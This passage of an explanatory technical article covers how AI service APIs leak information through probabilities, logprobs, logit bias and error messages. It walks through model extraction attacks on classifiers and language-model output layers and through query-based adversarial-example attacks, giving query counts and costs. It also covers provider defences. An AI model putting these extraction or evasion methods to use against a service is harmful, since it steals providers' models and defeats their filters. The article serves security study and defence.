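# How detailed outputs and anonymous access expose AI services to attack

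## What callers of an AI service see and what they can learn

An AI service is a machine-learning model that a company or laboratory runs on its own computers and lets other people use over the internet. Some services, such as photo classifiers and spam filters, sort inputs into categories. Others, such as ChatGPT, write text. The user sends a photograph, a question or a block of code and gets an answer, but never receives the model itself, a very large file of numbers called parameters. The provider sets the parameters during training and usually keeps them secret.

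Every answer depends on the model's parameters, so it carries some information about them and, through them, about the training data. One answer reveals almost nothing, but a caller can learn much more by sending a hundred thousand requests anonymously and choosing each one based on the earlier answers. How much more depends largely on how much detail the provider includes in each answer and what callers must show to get access. Restricting either also affects honest customers. For example, an insurer might send every claim that a model scores below 90% confidence to a human, which it cannot do if the service withholds the confidence score.

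### One request and its answer

Programs reach a model through an API (application programming interface). The provider publishes the API's address, a list of its settings and the format of its replies. A query is one request to the model and the answer it returns.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the company's APIs, shows an example request and reply. The caller asks a model named GPT-6.2 Astra to say hello in one sentence. The reply has several labelled fields, and the seven-word greeting fills only one of them. Another field records why the model stopped writing. The fields for a refusal and for probabilities are empty in this example. The last fields count tokens, the fragments of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that language models read and write. The request used 19 tokens, the answer used 10, and reasoning used none.

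Other services, and other settings of the same service, send back more or less than this. These are the outputs that matter for security:

- A hard label names only the chosen class ("dog"), with no measure of confidence.
- Class probabilities put a number on every class, or on the top few: dog 67%, wolf 24%, fox 9%.
- Logprobs are the language-model equivalent. A logprob is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to one token. When OpenAI introduced the setting in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), callers could also ask for up to five likely alternatives at each position; the reference page now allows 20.
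- An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, by which a model represents an input. Similar inputs get similar lists, which makes embeddings useful for search.
- Text is the ordinary product of a language model.
- A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the reasoning trace, the intermediate text that many recent models write before the final answer.
- Error messages and status notes accompany requests that fail or end early.

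OpenAI's guide to reasoning models explains that callers pay for reasoning tokens and see how many the model used, from a few hundred to tens of thousands, but cannot read them. To let the model continue from its earlier reasoning, a caller can request that reasoning as an encrypted block and send it back, unread, with the next request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that people using o3 and o4-mini see only a summary of the reasoning. According to a reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, an organisation must pass verification before it can get even these summaries.

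Error and status messages are an easily overlooked source of information for attackers. Some are fairly harmless, such as the HTTP error 400 that GPT-6 Astra returns when a request tries to switch off reasoning, which the guide already announces. But when an answer breaks off early, the status note shows whether it reached a token limit or the content filter stopped it. Someone probing the filter can use this to confirm that a given wording set it off.

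### From logits to probabilities

The probabilities start life as logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible class or next token. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(i) = e^z(i) / (e^z(1) + e^z(2) + … + e^z(n))

Here z(i) is the logit of class i, n is the number of classes and e is about 2.718. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the logits 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for fox. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 0.67 for dog, 0.24 for wolf and 0.09 for fox.

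The logarithms of those three probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, exactly one apart, as the logits were. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so softmax loses only the logits' common offset and preserves the gaps between them. A caller who receives every probability at full precision can therefore recover the logits up to that offset.

A language model does the same calculation over its whole vocabulary, which may run to 100,000 tokens or more. It picks one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Some APIs let the caller raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens with a setting called logit bias. In the example, a bias of +2 on "fox" would lift it from 9% to 42%, level with "dog". OpenAI's reference page lists values from −100, which bans a token, to 100, which forces it. Developers use logit bias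 to keep a word out of an answer or to restrict the model to "yes" or "no".

Some models available through an API do not return logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning, so they never return logprobs. OpenAI does not explain the rule there, so calling it a security measure would be a guess.

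### Black-box access and anonymous callers

A caller who can only send queries has black-box access and cannot see the model's parameters or code. White-box access means having both, as anyone does when the target is a model with published parameters. With the parameters, an attacker can calculate in one pass how a tiny change to each pixel of a photograph would move each logit, and can repeat the calculation many times without being observed. A black-box caller has to estimate these effects from queries. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, estimating them all once by changing one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries, though cleverer methods need far fewer.

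The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a standard vocabulary for attacks of this sort. In its current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, list six things that may define an attacker's reach over a predictive model, meaning one that classifies or forecasts:

- control of training data
- control of the model
- control of the inputs at the time of use
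- limits on control of the labels in the training data
- control of the source code
- query access

For models that generate content, Vassilev and colleagues add another attacker capability, control of resources such as web pages that the model will read while it works. Attackers need access to part of the developer's supply chain to tamper with a model or its source code, and they need a way to insert samples to poison its training data. They can get query access the same way an ordinary customer does. Vassilev and colleagues therefore call black-box attacks the most practical, because these attacks use interfaces that exist for normal use.

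Query access also varies in degree. For generative models, the NIST taxonomy grades it by how much the caller can steer generation (with logit bias, for instance) and by how much detail the model returns, such as whether the answer includes logprobs. Two callers with "black-box" access to the same model can therefore differ considerably in what they can control and see. The taxonomy uses "gray-box" for access between black-box and white-box, as when an attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. NIST has corrected the taxonomy's file since March 2025 and noted an error for a future revision, but the edition by Vassilev and colleagues is still the one on its publication page.

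Almost every caller leaves some trace, so few are strictly anonymous. When a free web page requires no login, the provider sees a network address and little else. Serious users more often have a paid account, which comes with an e-mail address and a payment card. But in many cases nobody has verified the holder's identity or checked whether the same person has many other accounts. Such a caller is still anonymous for security purposes, because the provider can close the account but cannot stop the person from opening another.

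Some customers of an AI service are companies whose own users type the questions. For these cases, OpenAI's API has an optional field for a code that stands for each end user. OpenAI advises developers to scramble the username or e-mail address first so that it receives no identifying information. It can then notice that one user of an application is misbehaving without learning who that person is. How well this works depends on the developer's sign-up process. If an application gives out new usernames on demand, its users can get new codes just as easily.

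### How much information one answer can hold

Information theory gives a rough measure of what detail is worth. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and ten such questions can single out one item among 1,024. A hard label among 1,000 classes therefore carries at most about 10 bits. If the service instead returns 1,000 probabilities, each stored as a 32-bit number, the answer has room for up to 32,000. The same arithmetic works for other outputs, taking a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for the language model:

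| Answer | Upper limit, in bits |
|---|---|
| Hard label among 1,000 classes | 10 |
| Label with its probability to the nearest percent | 17 |
| Label with its probability as a 32-bit number | 42 |
| Probabilities of all 1,000 classes | 32,000 |
| Text of 500 tokens | 8,300 |
| The same text with 20 alternatives and their logprobs per token | about 490,000 |

A small model with a million 32-bit parameters contains 32 million bits. A caller would need at least 3.2 million queries to get all of them from 10-bit answers, but could in principle do it in 1,000 queries if each answer had 32,000 bits.

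These are upper limits, and real answers carry much less information. Most of the 1,000 probabilities will be close to zero, and the last can be calculated from the others because they all add up to one. English text is predictable, so a token usually carries far less than the maximum of 17 bits. An attacker also doesn't need every parameter to the last digit, since a copy that behaves like the original is usually enough. For these reasons, the count doesn't predict how many queries an attack takes.

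Detailed outputs help an attacker because they reveal the effects of small changes. If a caller alters a photograph very slightly, the label will almost certainly stay "dog", and the caller learns almost nothing. But the probability may move from 0.6652 to 0.6649, which shows the caller how to alter the photograph next. A caller who sees only labels has to choose queries whose outcome is in doubt to learn much from each one. Finding out whether the label is "dog" yields about 0.08 of a bit of information if the caller could already predict the answer with 99% certainty, and a full bit if the odds were even. Attacks on services that return only labels therefore tend to search along the boundary between two classes.

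The table also shows that language models are hard to protect by removing numbers from their output. The text alone gives callers a lot of information, and providers can't withhold it because it is what customers pay for.

### What attackers want and what they spend

Someone who attacks a model through its answers usually has one of four aims. The first is a copy: model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or reproducing its behaviour from its answers. Another is to fool the model with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. An attacker may instead want to learn about the training data, for example whether a given patient's record was in it, which is called membership inference. Or the target may be hidden text, such as the instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, private documents supplied to the model, or its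 reasoning trace. (Queries can also serve to slow a service down with inputs that are costly to process, but that attack needs nothing from the answers.)

Achieving one of these aims can help with another. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards another attack, because someone with a good copy of the model can study it with white-box methods before attacking the original.

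People mostly copy language models through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do this with their own models to get small, cheap versions of large ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, distinguishes this authorised work from adversarial distillation, where the copier lacks the provider's permission and often has only the teacher's outputs. An authorised student may learn from the teacher's full probabilities or its internal activations. For the photograph above, the full probabilities would show that "dog" is the most likely label but "wolf" is also fairly likely, while a hard label would give only "dog". According to the Forum, an unauthorised student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing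 power the copier has for training. The student may also acquire the teacher's abilities without its safety measures.

An attacker's query budget is the number of queries their money, time and accounts allow, and some attacks need only a small one. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing part of a production language model*, spent under $20 to recover one layer of parameters from two OpenAI models. According to the NIST taxonomy, recent black-box techniques typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries. Larger attacks are also limited by time. At 60 queries a minute, the 3.2 million queries in the example above would take 37 days from one account and less than four from ten, which is one reason large copying campaigns spread their traffic across accounts. Attackers can also use fewer queries by preparing an input on an open model and sending only the finished version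 to the service.

Defences either make each answer less informative or make answers harder to get. Rounding or withholding probabilities does the first, while fees, rate limits (caps on how much one account may use in a given time) and identity checks do the second. Withholding a probability may only increase the number of requests a caller needs to learn it. Suppose a language model gives a token a probability of 67%, but the service stops reporting that figure. A caller can send the same request 100 times, count how often the token appears, and typically estimate the probability to within about five percentage points. With 10,000 requests, the estimate is typically within about half a point. Repeating a request doesn't help if a classifier returns only a label and always gives the same one for the same input, so the caller has to vary the input instead.

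Cryptographers can sometimes prove that no attacker will succeed under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that no such proof exists for the machine-learning methods in wide use, and warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries. Restrictions therefore make attacks harder without guaranteeing that they fail, and a provider choosing them has to guess how much an attacker would value a copy of the model, a successful deception or a stranger's medical record.

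## Deciding whether to return probabilities

Exact probabilities can reveal a model's parameters, but how many depends on the model. A caller can recover all the parameters of a small classifier from a few dozen answers. The best-known attack on commercial language models recovered only one layer out of many, and it required logit bias as well as logprobs. OpenAI and Google have since changed how their APIs combine the two.

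### Solving for a small classifier

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It has a weight for each feature of the input (a borrower's income, say, or age) and one further number, the bias. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and the bias, and puts the total t through a formula called the sigmoid, which turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

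The caller can reverse this step:

t = ln(p / (1 − p))

Every probability therefore gives the caller the value of t for an input they chose, which provides one linear equation in the weights and the bias. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough as long as no input repeats information from the others. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues found in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that this simple attack applied to every commercial prediction service they examined.

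Suppose a model has two features, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. Three queries are enough:

| Input | Returned probability | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.50 | bias |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.50 | first weight + bias |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.50 | second weight + bias |

The first row gives the bias directly, and subtracting it from the other two rows gives 2 and −1.

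On public data sets, Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a model, and never more than 113. The copies matched the originals on every test input, and an extraction would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices at the time.

The same idea works on classifiers with more than two classes and on small neural networks. The equations are no longer linear, so the attacker needs optimisation software to solve them. As a stand-in for a victim's model, the team used their own account on Amazon's service to train one that reads handwritten digits. They copied it with 650 queries, in 70 seconds, for seven cents. Copying a neural network with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. The queries, time and money needed to copy a model don't depend on how much data it was trained on, so a model that was expensive to train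 can still be cheap to copy.

Decision trees need a different method because there is no equation to solve. A tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. The score often differs from leaf to leaf, so an attacker can use it to identify which leaf an input reached. The attacker changes one feature at a time and notes when the score changes, which shows where each test splits the inputs. On the BigML service, Tramèr and colleagues copied a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves in 1,150 queries. They would have needed 1,722 if the service had not accepted inputs with missing features.

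### Rounding the scores or returning only labels

Rounding the probabilities is the mildest restriction. If the service in the example returned 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the same calculation would give weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and a bias of 0.41. These are 10% to 20% off, but the copy would make almost the same decisions. The original answers "yes" when the second feature is below 0.5 plus 2 times the first, and the copy would use the same rule with 2.21 in place of 2.

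A caller can also get around the rounding by sending more queries. The reported figure changes from 0.6 to 0.7 where the true probability is exactly 0.65, so t is 0.619 at that point. The caller can raise the first feature from zero and repeatedly halve the interval in which the change occurs, which locates the point at about 0.0595 and gives an exact equation again. Ten queries narrow any interval to about a thousandth of its width, so rounding to one decimal means this attacker needs perhaps ten or twenty times as many queries. This method requires features that can vary smoothly, and it fails when every feature is a yes or a no.

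Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding without that refinement. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack on multi-class logistic models. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack using labels alone. Trees were more sensitive, because rounding gives more leaves the same tag. Rounding to three or four decimals seriously weakened the attack on most of the classification trees, but two of the trees required rounding to two decimals. Rounding confidence scores did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identifies the leaf.

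A service can instead return only hard labels. The attacker then takes one input labelled "yes" and another labelled "no" and searches the line between them for the point where the label flips. At that point t is zero, which again gives an equation. Enough of these points determine the boundary, but not the scale of the parameters. Weights of 4 and −2 with a bias of 1 would produce the same labels as the example model for every input, so someone who only wants the model's decisions doesn't need to know which set is the real one.

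For two-class logistic models, this search took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as the attack using probabilities. Another method needs fewer queries. It trains a copy on the labels received so far, queries the service on the inputs the copy classifies with the least confidence, and repeats. It reached over 99% agreement in 827 queries on average. Multi-class models needed about 26,000 queries, roughly 100 times as many as with probabilities, but these would have cost only $2.60 at Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 per prediction. Against small neural networks, 108,200 queries per model gave 99.16% agreement on test inputs.

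Withholding probabilities therefore raised the price of copying these models from cents to dollars. That increase does little on its own to protect a small classifier, but a 50- or 100-fold increase may matter a great deal when a rate limit already slows the attack or when the model has many more parameters.

### Why logits give away a language model's last layer

Nobody knows how to work out all of a large language model's billions of parameters from its answers, but its last layer is much simpler than the rest. The earlier layers reduce the prompt to a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden vector. The last layer is a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching number in that token's row and adds up the results.

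Take a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and a hidden vector of only two numbers. Let the rows of the last layer be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 1). Three prompts might then produce:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits of A, B, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1, 4 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 2, 7 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2, −1, 1, 3, 3 |

An outside caller could see at most the last column. But the third set of logits is exactly the second minus the first, and the logits for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two sets. Five unrelated numbers would not keep following this pattern, so the model must compute each set of five from only two numbers.

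Nobody can spot this by eye in real models, so attackers calculate singular values, which measure how far a table of numbers extends in each independent direction. For the three sets of logits above, they are 10.9, 3.9 and 0. Two are above zero, so the hidden size is two. Rounding errors turn the zeros into very small numbers, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop. Logprobs determine the logits only up to a common offset, but the attacker can remove it without adding a dimension by subtracting one token's logit from all the others.

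Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six open models whose hidden sizes they knew. It was off by at most one for five of them, including LLaMA 65B, for which it correctly gave 8,192. For GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768. The team traced this difference to the model, which effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The same data also reveal the layer's parameters, but only in combination with an unknown matrix. If the caller writes the first two sets of logits in the example as the columns of a table, that table equals the true last layer multiplied by a two-by-two matrix the caller doesn't know. Many pairs of last layer and hidden vector produce identical logits, and Carlini and colleagues prove that, for the usual design of language model, the caller cannot tell from the outputs which pair is real.

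### Rebuilding all the logits from a short list

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned the full set of logits. But at the end of 2023 OpenAI's API returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens and accepted logit bias, which together were enough for an attacker to recover the full set.

In prompt 2 of the example, token E has the highest logit, 7. Token B has a logit of 1, too low to appear when the API returns only the top two logprobs. If the caller adds a bias of 10 to B, its logit rises to 11 and it appears in the list with E. B's logprob is now 4 above E's, and subtracting the bias shows that B's true logit is 6 below E's. This works because the gap between two tokens' logprobs after softmax equals the gap between their logits.

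With five logprobs per answer, the caller can keep one token as the reference and measure four others at a time. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt. The caller repeats this for a number of prompts slightly larger than the model's hidden size. Finding only the hidden size takes fewer queries, because the logits of a few thousand tokens are enough.

Carlini and colleagues also tried more restrictive APIs. In one, the service returned a single logprob, and callers could only lower a token's logit by 1 or leave it unchanged. Lowering an unlikely token's logit makes the top token very slightly more probable, and the size of that change reveals the unlikely token's probability. In another, the service returned no logprobs at all. *Language Model Inversion* (2023), by John Morris and colleagues, had already described a method that works without them,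 in which the caller raises a token's bias until the model picks it over its usual first choice. For example, if a bias of 5.9 on B still produces E but 6.1 produces B, the gap between their logits is about 6. Carlini and colleagues made this faster by testing many tokens in one request.

| API with logit bias returns | Queries per logit | Queries for 100,000 logits | Accuracy, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
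| Five logprobs | 0.25 | 25,000 | 23.0 |
| One logprob, with bias limited to −1 or 0 | 1.0 | 100,000 | 6.1 |
| Only the chosen token | 3.7 | 370,000 | 18.0 |

Withholding logprobs means this attack needs about 15 times as many queries, but does not prevent it. For a model with a hidden size of 4,096, the attacker would need about 100 million queries with five logprobs and 1.5 billion with none. At 1,000 queries a minute, the attack would take 71 days with logprobs and nearly three years without them.

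### What the 2024 attacks recovered

Two groups independently found this weakness and published within days of each other in March 2024. The models they attacked are now old, and the APIs have since changed.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two OpenAI models, Ada (hidden size 1,024) for $4 and Babbage (hidden size 2,048) for $12. OpenAI confirmed the sizes. After they used the real layer to work out the unknown matrix, the recovered parameters differed from the real ones by less than 0.001 on average. The researchers also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They did not extract these models' last layers, but estimated that doing so would cost under $2,000 for the "instruct" version and under $8,000 for the chat version.

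In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published their own estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden size. They collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from the chat model in February 2024 and found that the singular values dropped at an index between 4,600 and 4,650. They still judged 4,096 the most likely hidden size, because developers usually choose powers of two and any faulty answers in the collection would raise the estimate. About 500 faulty answers would explain the difference, but that is an inference. From 4,096 they guessed that the model had about 7 billion parameters, as other models of that width do, though they noted that some designs have many more at the same width.

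Neither group recovered the rest of the network. The method depends on the last step being linear, and Carlini and colleagues explain in a post about their paper that a single non-linear step is enough to break it. All the earlier layers contain such steps. An attacker who had only the last layer could not run the model. If the guesses for GPT-3.5 Turbo are right, that layer holds roughly 400 million of its 7 billion parameters, or 6%.

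Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. Finlayson and colleagues argue that the leak does providers little harm and lets customers check which model they are getting. Each model's logits occupy their own low-dimensional space, which works as a signature and changes when the provider retrains the model. A competitor who wants the model's abilities would do better to train on its output text, which requires no probabilities. Still, the hidden size is a trade secret that some providers want to keep, and the partial theft could become more useful if someone finds a way to extend it.

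### Separating logprobs from logit bias

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. According to their post, both limited requests that use logprobs and logit bias together. Finlayson and colleagues write that OpenAI still lets a caller steer the model with the bias, but returns the logprobs from before the bias is applied. In the earlier example, the caller could still make the model produce B, but the list would still show E and the runner-up.

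In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer wanted the probabilities of words such as "Arts" and "Sports" for a news classifier and learned that the API would no longer supply them on demand. Another set a logit bias of −100 on the word "blog", but the API still listed its probability as 32%. This result fits the new rule but doesn't prove it, because the same user reported that logit bias wasn't affecting the model's choice of words either.

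The change leaves the attacker with the slow search that uses only the chosen token. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, mapping the space in which its logits lie would cost about $500 with biased logprobs and about $16,000 without. They also point out that most of the expense comes at the start, because once an attacker has the map, a few thousand logits determine all the others for a new prompt. This cuts the later work by a factor of about 25.

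A recent result shows that logit bias leaks slightly more than was assumed in these attacks. In exact arithmetic, choosing tokens with logit bias reveals only the differences between logits, not their common offset. But computers round larger numbers more coarsely. In the 32-bit floating-point format, the spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at 32, so a tiny extra bias can tip the choice between two tokens just below 32 but be lost to rounding just above it. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) uses this to recover two original logits exactly in at most 52 queries. The other logits can then be calculated from the differences.

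Their method assumes that the model always picks the top token, that its logits do not vary between identical requests, and that the attacker knows their approximate range. It worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three open-source programs for running models, but commercial services may not meet these conditions. Chen and Gong propose a small fix: subtract the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias. In their tests, this hid the offset and left the model's choices unchanged. An attacker can still recover the gaps between logits, so the fix does not stop the older attack.

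The more thorough fix is to remove logit bias. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover all the probabilities from an API that lacks it, and Anthropic, which did not offer the setting, was not vulnerable to the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest offering a block-list instead to customers who only want to ban certain words. They caution that other settings, such as those controlling how randomly the model picks its words, might also leak logits.

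### What short lists and noise leave exposed

Suppose a provider has separated the two settings and wants to keep returning the 20 most likely tokens. As Sneiderman (2026) points out in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, 20 entries are about 0.01% of a 200,000-token vocabulary. Twenty is also far below the hidden size. A table with 20 columns has at most 20 nonzero singular values, so it can't reveal whether the hidden size is 2,048 or 4,096. The short list is a real obstacle if callers can't choose which tokens appear in it, but otherwise they only need to make more queries.

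Even a list of 20 logprobs reveals the number format in which the provider's computers store logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, showed that one answer is enough. Each format can represent only certain values. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose the top three logits are 20.125, 19.5 and 17.875. If these were the only tokens, their logprobs would be −0.495, −1.120 and −2.745. The gaps between them, 0.625 and 1.625, are multiples of 0.125. The attacker looks for a single offset that, added to all 20 logprobs, gives values the format can represent. That many numbers are very unlikely to fit by chance.

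Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16. A competitor can learn something from this about how a provider runs its models, but cannot recover any parameters from it. Rounding the logprobs to two decimals would not reliably hide the number format, since steps of 0.125 would still be visible.

A provider can also add a small amount of random noise to every logit, which blurs the drop in the singular values. If the noise is new each time, the attacker can average it out by repeating the request. Some services are already noisy unintentionally. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and saw the logprobs fluctuate around a stable average. Finlayson and colleagues found similar variation in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the same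 request could return any of several slightly different answers. They sorted the answers by the gap between the two most likely tokens, which neither the bias nor the rest of the list affects. They estimated that getting one full set of probabilities this way would take 133,000 queries, compared with 25,000 without the noise.

An attacker couldn't average away noise that depends only on the input, but an honest customer would also get the same wrong number every time. Carlini and colleagues also warn that enough noise to stop the attack could make the model less useful. To hide only the hidden size, they suggest that the provider add extra columns to the last layer and feed them random numbers too small to change the answers noticeably. In their test, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. A provider could also make the last step non-linear, which would block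 the attack altogether but requires training a new model.

A language model can return a short list of logprobs that ignores logit bias without revealing much about its parameters. The decision is harder for a small classifier, because its probabilities expose the whole model, and returning only hard labels slows theft without preventing it. The provider of such a classifier has to weigh the model's value to a thief against how customers use the scores. A later section discusses this tradeoff.

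### What providers return

Most models on the market now don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tested the models available through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and got logprobs from 164 of the 710 that responded, or 23%. The table dates each finding because these rules change.

| Provider | Date | What the API returned or allowed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2026 | Up to 20 logprobs per token and logit bias from −100 to 100; no logprobs from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI's documentation |
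| Google | 2026 (publication) | Logprobs from Gemini 2.0 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Google | March 2024 | Limits on combining logprobs with logit bias | Carlini and colleagues |
| Anthropic | March 2024 | No logit bias | Carlini and colleagues |
| xAI | December 2025 | 8 logprobs per token | Chauvin and colleagues |
| Microsoft Azure, Fireworks AI | December 2025 | 5 logprobs per token | Chauvin and colleagues |
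| Others with logprobs on OpenRouter | December 2025 | 20 logprobs per token | Chauvin and colleagues |

Only the OpenAI row comes from the provider's own documentation. The others come from outside researchers' findings, and the rows from 2024 are more than two years old, so those APIs may have changed. Providers can also change an API without warning. On 24 September 2025, some time between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC, Chauvin and colleagues' single-token requests to the GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter began to fail. OpenAI had started to require at least 16 tokens of output on that route, though not on its own API.

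## Measuring how easily callers can find inputs that fool the model

An attacker can fool a classifier without copying it by using all their queries on a single input, such as a photograph that a marketplace's filter keeps rejecting. They change the photograph slightly, submit it, and use the answer to choose the next change. The attack succeeds when the filter accepts a version that still looks the same to people.

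Image classifiers are the best-studied targets, and most of the experiments below use ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong answer, which is harder to get when there are many classes. Researchers limit how much the attack may change the image. Each pixel in a colour image has three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, and a typical limit lets each number change by at most 5% of that range, or about 13.

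### Following the score

If a service returns probabilities, an attacker can measure how each number in the image affects them. They raise one number slightly, then lower it slightly from its original value, and record the probability each time. The difference between the two probabilities, divided by the difference between the raised and lowered values, is the effect of that number. The list of these effects is called the gradient.

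A 224 by 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so measuring the full gradient this way, with two queries per number, takes 301,056 queries. The earlier figure of 150,000 is for changing each number in one direction only, which is less accurate. Because the gradient changes as the image changes, an attack that took 100 steps and measured the gradient afresh each time would need about 30 million queries.

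*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimated the effects of 128 numbers at a time and updated the image after each batch, rather than measuring the whole gradient. It also designed the change on a coarse 32 by 32 grid and enlarged it to fit the image, which reduced the numbers to choose from 268,203 to 3,072. Against Inception-v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. It measured up to 192,000 effects per image at two queries each, for a total of up to 384,000 queries.

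They also tried a targeted attack on one difficult image, aiming to make the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano. The classifier first labeled it "grand piano" after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries. They did not test a commercial service.

Changing all the numbers at once is much cheaper, as Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) showed in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. The attacker adds a faint pattern of random noise to the image and sends it, then subtracts the same pattern from the original and sends that. If the probability of the target class is higher with the noise added, the pattern is a useful direction to move in. The attacker repeats this with other patterns and combines them, giving more weight to those with larger effects:

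gradient ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × sum of [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] × u

Here x is the image, u is one noise pattern, σ is its strength, n is the number of patterns and P is the probability of the target class.

Suppose an image had only two numbers. Raising the first by one level adds 0.3 percentage points to the probability of "wolf", and raising the second subtracts 0.1. The pattern (+1, +1) then adds 0.2 points, and the pattern (+1, −1) adds 0.4. Multiplying each pattern by its effect and adding the results gives (0.6, −0.2). Dividing by two, the number of patterns, gives the true gradient, (0.3, −0.1).

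Using two patterns for an image of two numbers saves no queries, but using far fewer patterns than the image has numbers does. Ilyas and colleagues used batches of 50 noisy images. An estimate from so few is very rough, but for small changes it does not point the wrong way, because each pattern adds the square of its own effect to the predicted rise in probability. The attacker can therefore make progress through many inexact steps that each need few queries.

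Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with a randomly chosen target class for each image and a limit of 5% on the change to any number:

| The service returned | Images tested | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

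If a service returns only the top probability, an attacker cannot see the score of a target class that ranks lower. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a photograph of the target class and gradually made it more like the original image, while keeping the target class ranked first.

When the service returned only labels, the attack estimated the missing score by sending 50 slightly noisy copies of the image and counting how many kept the target label. If 45 do, the image is probably further from the model's decision boundary than if 30 do. Each estimate takes 50 queries instead of one, and the median number of queries rose by a factor of 54.

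According to the paper, Clarifai, a commercial image service, charges at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, ignoring the free allowance, the three median query counts in the table would cost about $28, $119 and $6,480.

The team also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned a list of labels of varying length with confidence scores that did not add up to one. They altered a photograph of skiers until the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, although people could still see the skiers. This attack allowed changes of up to 10%, twice the limit in the other tests. The result shows that the method can work on a commercial system, but the team reported only one image and no query count, so the success rate is unknown.

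### Searching with labels alone

A label-only attack can also start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced this approach, the Boundary Attack, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. An untargeted attack starts with random noise, and a targeted one starts with a photograph of the target class. In each round, the attacker takes a random step that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, then a small step towards the original. The attacker keeps the new image if the label is still wrong and discards it otherwise. Over many rounds, the image follows the boundary between the right and wrong labels and comes to look like the original.

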